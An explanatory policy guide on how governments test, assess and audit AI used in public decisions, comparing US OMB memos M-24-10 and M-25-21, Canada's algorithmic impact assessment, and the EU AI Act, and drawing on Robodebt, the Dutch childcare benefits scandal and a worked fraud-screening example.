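# Testing, impact assessment and auditing of government AI systems: what a practice guide needs to specify

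## What testing and auditing rules for government AI are meant to do

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out suspicious benefit claims, summarise medical records, verify identities and answer phone calls. Since about 2019, several governments have written rules that require agencies to check how such a system behaves before officials act on its output, and to keep checking while they use it. The rules address the worry that someone misjudged by a benefits office's software cannot go elsewhere, as a shop's customer could, and that the same error repeats for everyone in the same position.

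US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, the public list they must file each year, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning roughly that the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. Government Executive reports that the total rose 105% from 2024, while Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), puts the increase at 69%. They start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive uses 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply roughly 2,130. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, so the real number of uses is higher.

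### The checks and the question each one answers

A hypothetical example makes the different checks easier to tell apart. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year and wants to buy a tool that gives each claim a fraud score. Staff would investigate every claim that scored above a cut-off and would not pay it until they finished. For the arithmetic, assume that 2,000 of the claims are fraudulent and 98,000 are honest, although the agency would not know the exact split.

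Before spending any money on the tool, the agency should write an impact assessment that explains what the tool is for and whom it could hurt. The assessment covers the data behind the tool, the benefit the agency expects compared with how investigators choose claims today, and what happens to an honest family whose payment stops for six weeks. Officials can complete it without running the tool.

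Pre-deployment testing measures how often the tool is wrong. The agency runs the tool on claims whose true outcome it already knows and counts the errors. For claimants, the most important figure is the false positive rate, the share of honest claims that the tool flags.

Someone has to read the assessment and the test results and decide whether the agency will use the tool, knowing what could still go wrong. This step is called approval, and under American rules the official who gives it signs a "risk acceptance".

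After a tool goes live, fraudsters may adapt, the vendor may release a new version, or a recession may change who applies. Monitoring checks whether the tool still performs as it did in the test. An audit checks more broadly whether the system and the agency's use of it meet stated criteria, and it must be done by someone who neither built the system nor runs it.

Testing, impact assessment and auditing are easy to confuse. An impact assessment with no error rate is not a test, even if it is sixty pages long. A vendor's accuracy figure from another country's claims comes from a test, but it doesn't measure how accurate the system is on the agency's own claims.

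### Two failures

Robodebt was the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Benefit recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, and the size of their benefit depended on those reports. The scheme took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported, as the Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the system would find 13 fortnights of undeclared income. Unless the person could explain the discrepancy, the scheme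 treated it as a debt.

The government expected the budget package that contained the Robodebt scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach, the judge who approved the latest settlement, called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". In addition to refunds, the Commonwealth agreed to pay A$112 million in 2021 and up to A$548.5 million more under the 2026 settlement.

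Officials could have found the flaw in robodebt's income averaging in 2015 by testing it on a few thousand people whose fortnightly earnings they had already confirmed. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University later analysed data from the Department of Social Services and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

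Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services identified the legal fault in late 2014, when they warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. A minute to ministers in February 2015, which the social services minister signed, noted that the law would need changing. By 3 March the proposal going to Cabinet did not mention legal risk and stated that no legislation was necessary, according to the Royal Commission findings that Beach quotes. The proposal that Cabinet approved left out the need for new legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended attaching any legal advice about the need for legislation to the proposal that ministers see. It also recommended that the government consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

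Monitoring helps only if somebody has a duty to act on the warnings it produces. It is doubtful that better monitoring would have ended Robodebt sooner. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme ran, which is about as clear a warning as monitoring could produce, and the Commonwealth carried on.

In the Netherlands, part of the fault lay in the data the software used. For years the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay whole years of benefit, often over small errors in their paperwork. A parliamentary committee titled its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one indicator in a system for picking out risky applications had been whether the applicant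 held Dutch nationality. It also found that in 2018 the administration still had records of the dual nationality of some 1.4 million people, years after it should have deleted them. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

An impact assessment that listed every input and required a reason for each would have shown a reviewer that the system used nationality. A test that compared how often the system flagged honest Dutch and honest foreign applicants could have found the effect even if a less obvious field had carried the same information. But if limited to the model, neither check would have addressed officials' practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small error. The assessment also has to cover what the agency does after the system flags a claimant.

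### From Canada's directive to M-25-21

Under Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire about the system it wants to use, and the answers produce a risk score. The score places the system in one of four levels, with higher levels carrying stricter requirements on matters such as peer review, notice and human oversight. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that the only firm barrier to using a system is the required approval. An assistant deputy minister can approve systems at the two lower levels, the head of the department must approve those at the third, and the Treasury Board, which oversees management across the Canadian government, must approve those at the fourth. Because safeguards lower the score, a department can offset one kind of risk by guarding against another.

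Washington took a longer road. A 2020 executive order from the first Trump administration set out nine principles for federal AI and started the inventories. Congress, in 2020 and again in 2022, told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, to write guidance. In October 2022 the Biden White House published a white paper called the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and some of its sentences on testing passed almost unchanged into the guidance that OMB finally issued in March 2024. That was memorandum M-24-10, by OMB's then director, Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, on 3 April 2025, her successor replaced it with M-25-21: Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set seven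 minimum practices for high-impact AI. Detecting fraud against government services is on the list of uses that count as high-impact unless the agency documents otherwise, so the invented agency, if it were federal, should expect to follow all seven:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, if necessary by querying the vendor's service or sending the vendor test data.
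2. Complete an impact assessment that covers purpose, benefits, data, possible harms, costs and plans for reassessment, and that includes an independent reviewer's findings and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor the system in use for harm, for faults, and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.
4. Train operators, periodically and on the particular system, to interpret its output and act on it.
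5. Provide human oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people whom a decision affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment on the system, where appropriate, and take account of what they tell the agency.

Approval is part of the second practice. The list does not include an outside audit. The independent reviewer works for the agency and must have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer reviews the impact assessment but does not have to examine the system itself.

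Friedler and Selbst compared the second Trump administration's memo with the Biden administration's and found mostly continuity. (Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden memo, so she has a stake in its legacy, but anyone can check the comparison against the two texts.) The definition of AI still excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote, so it would not cover Robodebt's averaging. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and their inventories, and they must still stop using a covered system that does not meet the minimum practices.

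The cuts mainly affected duties owed to individuals and provisions on discrimination. Agencies no longer have to tell people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them, or offer a way to opt out. The cuts also removed the words "equity" and "bias" and the explicit instruction to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. Vought shortened the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700. Friedler and Selbst allow that some deletions may be tidying, but they read the ones on discrimination as deliberate.

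Losing the opt-out changes nothing for the fraud-screening agency, because Young's memo had already exempted fraud detection from it. The memo's duty to notify did apply, and the memo gave labelling a transaction as fraudulent as an example. Under M-25-21, which drops that duty, a claimant whose payment stops may never learn that a score triggered the investigation, unless another law requires the agency to explain.

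### A requirement without a pass mark

M-24-10 required an agency to show through test results that a system would achieve its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks, "or else the agency should not use the AI". M-25-21 dropped this final clause from its testing practice, which was the most important cut to the testing rules. Elsewhere, M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but it does not define that level. M-24-10 did not set a numerical threshold either.

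The requirement to "conduct pre-deployment testing" doesn't specify which claims the fraud-screening agency must test the vendor's tool on, or what result counts as a pass. The agency could use 200 old claims or 5,000 recent ones and argue in either case that the test reflects real-world outcomes. If the larger test showed that the tool flags 5% of honest claims, 4,900 honest people a year would wait for money while investigators looked into them, and the agency still wouldn't know whether the tool had passed.

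This is less of an oversight than it looks. Friedler and Selbst describe the memos as "intermediate instruments", specific enough for an agency to act on and general enough to fit every agency. The same text has to serve a system that detects invasive bullfrogs for the Department of the Interior and one that estimates veterans' risk of suicide, and no single error rate makes sense for both. OMB also lacks the staff to judge thousands of uses on their merits, so it asks for steps that it can tick off. The cost of that design is that an agency can complete every step and still put a bad tool into service. (Many have not documented even the steps: by Brookings' count, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required risk information.)

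A principle states an aim, such as "accurate, reliable, and effective", one of the nine in the 2020 order. A requirement names something the agency must do, and an inspector can check whether the agency did it. Officials also need a practice guide that sets out how to do it for a particular kind of use and what result is good enough. For fraud screening, the guide might require the agency to draw 5,000 closed claims at random from the past year, none of which the vendor has seen, and have investigators establish the true outcome of each. The agency would then report the share of honest claims that the tool flags, overall and for each main group of claimants. If any of those shares exceeded 2%, the agency could not deploy the tool. The head of the benefits programme would sign the result.

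The agency and these numbers are invented, but somebody would have to defend the numbers in a real guide. A 2% false positive rate would still put 1,960 honest claimants a year under investigation. Testing cannot settle whether the fraud the tool catches justifies those investigations, because that is a political judgment. But a written limit gives claimants and vendors a figure to dispute and sets a standard that a tool can fail to meet.

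## Deciding which systems must be assessed and tested

A limit on a tool's errors protects claimants only if the rules cover that tool. Under M-25-21, the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether the seven minimum practices apply to it.

### What counts as AI

Vought takes the definition of AI from a 2019 defence act and adds notes on how to read it. Under these notes, no system is too simple to count as AI, so a formula with two variables qualifies if a computer fitted it to data. Robodebt's averaging would still fall outside the definition because it followed only "human-defined rules".

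A definition of AI that covers only systems that learn from data would exclude a fraud score in which investigators decided that a new bank account is worth three points and a change of address two. If a vendor's software had learned the same points from past cases, the agency would have to treat the score as AI. An honest claimant flagged by the score would wait just as long for the money in either case.

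The reason for the exclusion is that anyone can read a written rule and compare it with the law, whereas a learned model's errors usually appear only when somebody runs it. But Robodebt's rule was readable, and it still ran for more than four years.

The line is also hard to apply. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that two agencies' inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

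Canada's directive defines its scope by what a system does. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision. It explicitly includes rules-based systems, so a system like Robodebt would have needed an assessment in Canada.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers companies as well as public bodies, is closer to the American memo on this point. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output, so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that not every automated decision-making system is covered. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the Act too.

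### The "principal basis" condition

Not every AI system must be assessed and tested. Vought defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. The memo does not define "principal basis", but it states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. A footnote adds that AI can be part of the process behind such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

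The fraud-screening agency could argue that its tool is high-impact or that it isn't. The agency refuses a claim only after an investigator has gathered evidence, so the score is arguably not a principal basis for the refusal. But it also withholds payment while it investigates, solely because of the score. The tool's classification therefore depends on which decision the official considers when filling in the form.

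The Biden memo's test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the fraud score would have met it on either reading. Friedler told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, because AI so often informs a human who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

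Vought's memo lists fifteen categories of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, so that they don't have to argue every case from scratch. The categories include medical diagnosis, fraud detection, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of people who want to enter the country, and federal hiring. But the list is weakened by its wording, which covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these categories. Whether a system meets that description is the hardest question, and an agency could answer it in its own favour and conclude that the presumption never arose. Elsewhere the memo supports a stricter reading, in which any use in a listed category is high-impact until an official documents why it isn't.

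### Two ways out

Even on the stricter reading, an agency can rebut the presumption more easily than it can waive one of the seven practices. To rebut it, "an appropriate agency official" writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the determination at any time. Nobody outside the programme has to agree beforehand. The chief AI officer passes the determination to OMB on request. A table at the end of the memo requires agencies to report determinations directly, but the paragraph it cites deals only with waivers. A waiver from even one practice requires the chief AI officer's personal decision and a report to OMB within 30 days.

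Publication might partly make up for this, because agencies must publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* gave agencies a deadline and a web location only for summaries of waivers, and did not mention summaries of determinations.

The other way out is to call the use a pilot. Vought exempts pilots from the minimum practices on four conditions:

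- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, "when possible".
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

None of these includes a number. For the inventory, OMB defines a pilot circularly, as a use "deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity", and cites the memo's paragraph on waivers instead of the one on pilots. The inventory covers testing and impact assessments only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, so a pilot can run without the public learning whether anyone tested it. Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed.

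Suppose the fraud-screening agency ran a six-month pilot on a fifth of its claims, or 10,000 claims, of which 9,800 were honest. If the tool flagged 5% of the honest claims, 490 people would have their payments stopped by a system that nobody had to test. They could not opt out either, because the agency only has to offer that choice "when possible", and it can't let fraudsters decline a fraud check.

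### How agencies have used the label

To see whether agencies had reclassified systems when the definition changed, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 85% (175 uses) kept an equivalent label in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. The downgraded uses included machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. More than half of the 32 were downgraded because their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies upgraded eight uses, some of them in health care billing and diagnosis.

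The matched uses show no large-scale loss of the label, but they account for only 207 of the 351 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024. The other 144 may have ended, changed their names or lost the label, and the matching cannot show which. A comparison over time also misses any system that first appeared in 2025 and never had the label.

In the new inventory, FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies had marked as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one for every four labelled high-impact. Some agencies removed the label around 3 April 2026, the deadline for putting the minimum practices in place. The timing looks bad, but the deadline may also have prompted agencies to re-examine hasty classifications. Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow" and said many agencies had relied on its "principal basis" wording.

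Agencies differ in how carefully they decide which systems must be assessed and tested. The Department of Transportation has a standing committee that advises its chief data and AI officer about effects on rights and safety, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. A working group at the Department of Energy wrote a checklist.

### The hiring memo

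The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the fullest official reading of "principal basis". In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), advised agencies on 27 August that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, although hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The advice is OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency must still make its own determination.

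Kupor argues that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's own work, not the AI's output, justifies the decision. Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal", so a human in the loop does not by itself exempt a system. If officials in practice ratify the software's output without looking at the underlying record, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

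This reasoning applies not just to drafting job advertisements but also to software that screens résumés, proposes whom to reject, and scores and ranks candidates, provided that an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If nobody can trace a tool's scores, the tool remains high-impact.

This is a defensible reading of "principal basis", but it depends on whether reviewers would reach the same result from the documents alone, which the agency may not have measured when the official signs the determination. Someone with 600 applications and a ranked list will probably open the files at the top. The people at the bottom may get no independent review, and they are the ones the tool has harmed if it is wrong. If the official does read all 600 files in full, much of the time saving disappears, and saving time was a large part of the point. OPM's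 *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies have been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

Kupor addresses some of this by saying that agencies should check the accuracy of screening tools by sampling, especially where an applicant could drop out of consideration, and should revisit a determination if tests or audits show that the review isn't working. Agencies must also verify that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly. But once the official has signed, M-25-21 no longer requires the pre-deployment test or the monitoring that could show whether the reviewers are independent.

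In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still fall outside the safeguards. The most striking example was the evaluation of individual applicants.

### The EU's list and its exemption

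European law gives human review much less weight at this stage. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including public benefits, employment, policing and migration. A system is high-risk if its provider, usually the vendor, intends it for a listed use. The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

Article 6(3) then lets the provider exempt a system that falls under Annex III but only does one of the following:

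- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks people's applications is unlikely to qualify as a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, can never use the exemption. The ranking tool that Kupor would exclude from the American category would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe.

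The fraud-screening tool is high-risk too. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler. That system is high-risk because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension, which settles the ambiguity that M-25-21 leaves open. The same page exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. This exemption is harder to defend, because a summary that omits a diagnosis can cause a claim to fail just as a low score can. It relies on the case handler to go back to the reports, much as Kupor relies on the hiring official.

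Europe's version also has weaknesses. Providers classify their own systems, though national authorities supervise them, and the guidelines are a non-binding draft. The obligations also do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

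### How wide the trigger should be

The main argument for a narrow trigger is that agencies are short of the assessors, testers and independent reviewers that the minimum practices need. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that in the first published count under the Biden memo, agencies had flagged 227 uses, and 206 of them received extensions of up to a year. Independent evaluation was among the requirements for which agencies most often wanted more time. Hiring has not closed the gap. Brookings found only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. If the trigger covered every search tool and summariser, assessing them would delay the assessment of the fraud screen. Delaying a tool also hurts people whose claims it would have sped up.

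Exempting a harmful tool is a harder mistake to correct than testing a harmless one. Unnecessary testing takes some staff time, but the agency learns that the tool is harmless. If it exempts a harmful tool, it may collect no error rates and so have little reason to look again. The programme that wants the tool can also be the one deciding whether it must be tested.

The better design is to cover a broad range of systems and increase the duties with the risk, roughly as Canada's directive does. M-25-21 allows this because it calls for practices in proportion to the anticipated risk. A summariser might need a one-page assessment and a check of 200 summaries against the originals, while the fraud score would need the full set of practices.

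A practice guide cannot change the memo's definition, but it can explain how to apply it. For "principal basis", the guide could have the agency list every action that follows from the output, including an investigation, a delay or a lower place in a queue. For each action, the agency would check its records for evidence that the person would have received the same treatment if no official had seen the output. Without that evidence, it would treat the use as high-impact.

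The guide needs to cap the number of people a pilot can affect, require an end date, and bar renewal until the agency has published results. At the 5% rate, a pilot limited to 1,000 claims and 90 days would wrongly flag about 49 honest claimants instead of 490. Where people cannot opt out, the agency could run a shadow test, in which the tool scores live claims but nobody acts on the scores.

A downgrade needs review by someone outside the programme, and Transportation's committee shows that an agency can set up a body to do this. The reviewer would see the list of actions and the records behind it, and the agency would publish the reason for the decision next to the system's inventory entry. For the FBI's threat-triage tools, that would mean explaining what an agent does with a tip that the software ranks low.

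## Writing an impact assessment that can change a decision

Once an agency accepts that a tool is high-impact, M-25-21 requires it to complete an impact assessment before deployment. If officials write the assessment after they have signed a contract and announced a launch date, it mostly describes a choice they have already made. An assessment can change that choice only if it contains facts that could count against the tool and reaches someone who can still cancel the project.

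### The seven elements and their evidence

Vought lists seven elements that every assessment must cover. The memo gives little detail on how much evidence is enough, so the last column contains suggestions for the evidence the fraud-screening agency would need.

| Element | What the memo requires | Useful evidence for the fraud screen |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | Metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the existing process | How many frauds investigators find now, and from how many investigations |
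| Data and model | A summary of the data and its fitness for the purpose, including any information on legally protected groups | Every input with a reason for using it, and an account of how past claims came to be labelled fraudulent |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with planned mitigation | How many honest claimants would have payments stopped, and for how long |
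| Reassessment | A schedule, and procedures for retesting after a significant modification | A date, and a list of changes that trigger a new test |
| Cost | Direct costs and any expected savings | The licence and the extra investigators, set against the money recovered after appeals |
| Independent review | Concerns and gaps identified by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool | The reviewer's comments, with a written answer to each |
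| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person who accepts the risk | A named official with the power to cancel the project |

The comparison with the existing process is the best evidence of whether a tool is worth having. It is also easy to fudge, because the memo accepts qualitative analysis in place of numbers. Suppose investigators now examine 3,000 claims a year on their own judgment, find 600 frauds and hold up 2,400 honest claims. The vendor's tool would catch 1,400 of the 2,000 frauds and flag 5% of the honest claims, or 4,900.

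The tool would find 800 more frauds than the agency's current method, though a vendor would claim all 1,400 in a sales presentation. It would also delay 2,500 more honest people and require 6,300 investigations instead of 3,000. If each delay lasts six weeks, honest claimants would wait a combined 29,400 weeks for their money with the tool. The agency would also want to know how many frauds its investigators could find without the tool if they had the staff for 6,300 investigations. It might still buy the tool, but the official who signs would know how many delays and investigations it would add.

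The memo requires the agency to show the reviewer's comments to the person accepting the risk, so that person can't later claim to have been unaware of them. But it doesn't require anyone to answer the comments.

Agencies get the least help with the privacy element. The memo directs them to refer to their privacy impact assessments, which a 2002 law requires for government systems that handle identifiable information. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that federal guidance does not explain how to make those assessments cover the risks AI brings. A fraud screen that combines tax, address and bank records might reveal an illness or a separation that the claimant never reported, and an official following the usual privacy form could miss that risk.

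GAO convened 12 experts, who named 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. It judged that OMB guidance could reasonably address ten of them, and found that the guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight. But GAO assessed only the text of the guidance, and its standard for "fully addressed" was generous. It counted the shortage of skilled staff as fully addressed because the guidance tells agencies to recruit and train people. The gaps include how to test a model without exposing sensitive data and how to measure whether privacy protections work. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps or help agencies share what they know, and OMB did not comment.

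### Canada's assessment as a calculation

Canada turned its assessment into a scoring algorithm. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version works as follows:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk. Its answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points: 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for impact and 55 for data.
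2. It answers 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, for a mitigation score of at most 77.
3. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Below that, the raw score stands.
4. The tool expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum raw score, and the percentage determines the level.

The point ranges below assume that the tool rounds to the nearest whole percent.

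| Level | Percentage | Points | Expert reviewers | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | 0–43 | None | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50 | 44–85 | At least one | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75 | 86–127 | At least one | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100 | 128–169 | At least two | A human | Treasury Board |

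The reviewer numbers match those in the Government of Canada's peer review guide (2025). Other duties increase with the level. Before the June 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a plain-language notice to the public from Level II upwards. It also required staff to complete training courses at Level III and to repeat them at Level IV.

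Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the points accumulate in a real case. Canada's employment insurance programme generates about 300,000 recalculations a year, when new information arrives about a claim. The department trained a model to predict which old recalculations would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the "no change" group so that officers could concentrate on the rest.

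The model scored 30 points under an older version of the questionnaire. Of these, 18 came from questions about data, including four because the system used personal information and four because it connected to other IT systems. The maximum was apparently 126, the figure in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A score of 30 is 24% of that, which is Level I, three points short of Level II. The department therefore did not have to get an expert review or give public notice.

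If the invented fraud screen gets the same answers, except that the vendor keeps its algorithm secret and nobody can easily explain the scores, its total rises by six points to 36. That is 29% of the maximum, so the tool moves up to Level II and the agency has to find an expert reviewer and tell claimants about the system. This score does not yet include the harm from stopped payments, so a form completed honestly would score higher.

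Safeguards can lower a system's level. Suppose that under the current weights the fraud screen's answers come to 92 points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but one more triggers the deduction and lowers the score to 78.2, or 46%, which is Level II. At that level the system may make the final decision without a human, and the head of the department no longer has to approve it. In the older version, a department could earn two points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, whatever the tests found.

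Because the tool adds up the points from all its questions, severe harm alone cannot raise a system's level very far. A system with full marks for impact and type of decision would score 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. Most real systems will also score points on other questions, as the employment insurance model did. Still, it is odd that the data questions carry more weight than the impact questions.

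The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that has never investigated how long the harm from an error lasts would therefore score the same as one that has found the harm to be brief. An unknown answer should count as high risk until somebody has investigated it.

The score is a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, but no score, however high, amounts to a refusal.

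### Australia's tool and Europe's Article 27

Australia's twelve-section impact assessment tool, which 21 agencies piloted in 2024, keeps unlike risks separate instead of adding them up. Officials begin by rating each kind of risk by its likelihood and consequences. If every rating is low, they can stop early. Otherwise, they complete the full assessment. One serious risk is therefore enough to require a closer look, however well the agency handles its data. The weakness is that the people rating the risks may want the project to go ahead.

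Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027. The public body must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people it could affect. It must also set out the specific harms those people might suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

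For the fraud screen, this would require the agency to plan for cases where an honest family's payment stops. The American memo covers complaints in its practice on appeals. But Article 27 does not require a comparison with the existing process or an account of costs, so an agency could describe every harm accurately and never discover that its investigators do nearly as well without the tool. The agency must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises such systems, of the assessment's result, but it does not have to wait for permission.

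### Hearing from claimants and publishing the result

People who deal with a benefits office know things that its data does not contain. An adviser at a homeless shelter could point out that forty residents share an address and eventually use the same bank branch, which a fraud model may flag as a ring of false claims. If the agency hears this at the design stage, it can remove the address field or test the tool on shelter residents. Otherwise, it would find out after launch, when the residents had already been left without money.

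None of these systems makes that conversation compulsory. M-25-21 requires an option to submit feedback, where appropriate, and a recital to the AI Act only suggests involving representatives of affected groups. In Canada, consultation earns at most 10 of the 77 points for mitigation, so a department that consults nobody can still reach the 62 it needs for the deduction. The employment insurance team consulted legal, privacy, policy, data and communications colleagues, but nobody outside the government.

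Canada has stronger publication rules than the United States or the EU. A Canadian department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must publish the second version on the government's open data portal. In the United States, M-25-21 requires agencies to document their assessments but not to publish them. Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies enter a summary in an EU database, but the entries for policing and migration are not public.

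Even in Canada, few impact assessments have been published. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than four years after compliance became mandatory for new systems. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries. Many of those systems play no part in the administrative decisions that the directive covers, so the gap between the two numbers does not prove that hundreds of projects broke the rules.

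For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems served internal purposes. They coded each entry for what it disclosed about the technology, the bureaucratic process and the discretion of the people involved. The entries described what the tools could do but largely left out how staff used their own judgment, what training they needed and how they handled uncertain output. They call the result "visibility without contestability", meaning that a claimant can learn that a system exists without learning enough to challenge what it did.

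That judgment rests on the wording of the register, as the study did not examine how the systems behave or how offices use them. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* also describes the register as an early version that officials assembled from existing records, including the published assessments. Some of the register's gaps may come from those records, for example where an assessment never explained what an officer does with a score.

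### Does self-assessment become form-filling?

The employment insurance assessment gives the critics good grounds for complaint. Its answer on expected benefits begins by saying that the model aims to reduce the backlog and so ease officers' workload. The department gave the same paragraph in answer to five more questions, including why the effects of the decision would be reversible and brief, why it would have little effect on people's rights, and why it would have little effect on their equality, dignity and privacy. A smaller backlog doesn't explain any of these. The department also stated that there were "no trade-offs" between claimants' interests and the programme's objectives.

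The form gives the model an accuracy rate of 90% on "claims with no change in benefits". Its worst case is a person who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model labels "no change". If the 90% means that 90% of the claims labelled "no change" really have none, then for every 100,000 claims the model closes, 10,000 people have the wrong benefit, some too low and some too high. If it means that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, the number of people with the wrong benefit can't be calculated from that figure. Random spot checks would catch some of the errors, and officers would recalculate a claim if the person asked, but people who don't know about an error have no reason to ask.

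A reviewer could have raised this in five minutes. At Level I, the department did not need one.

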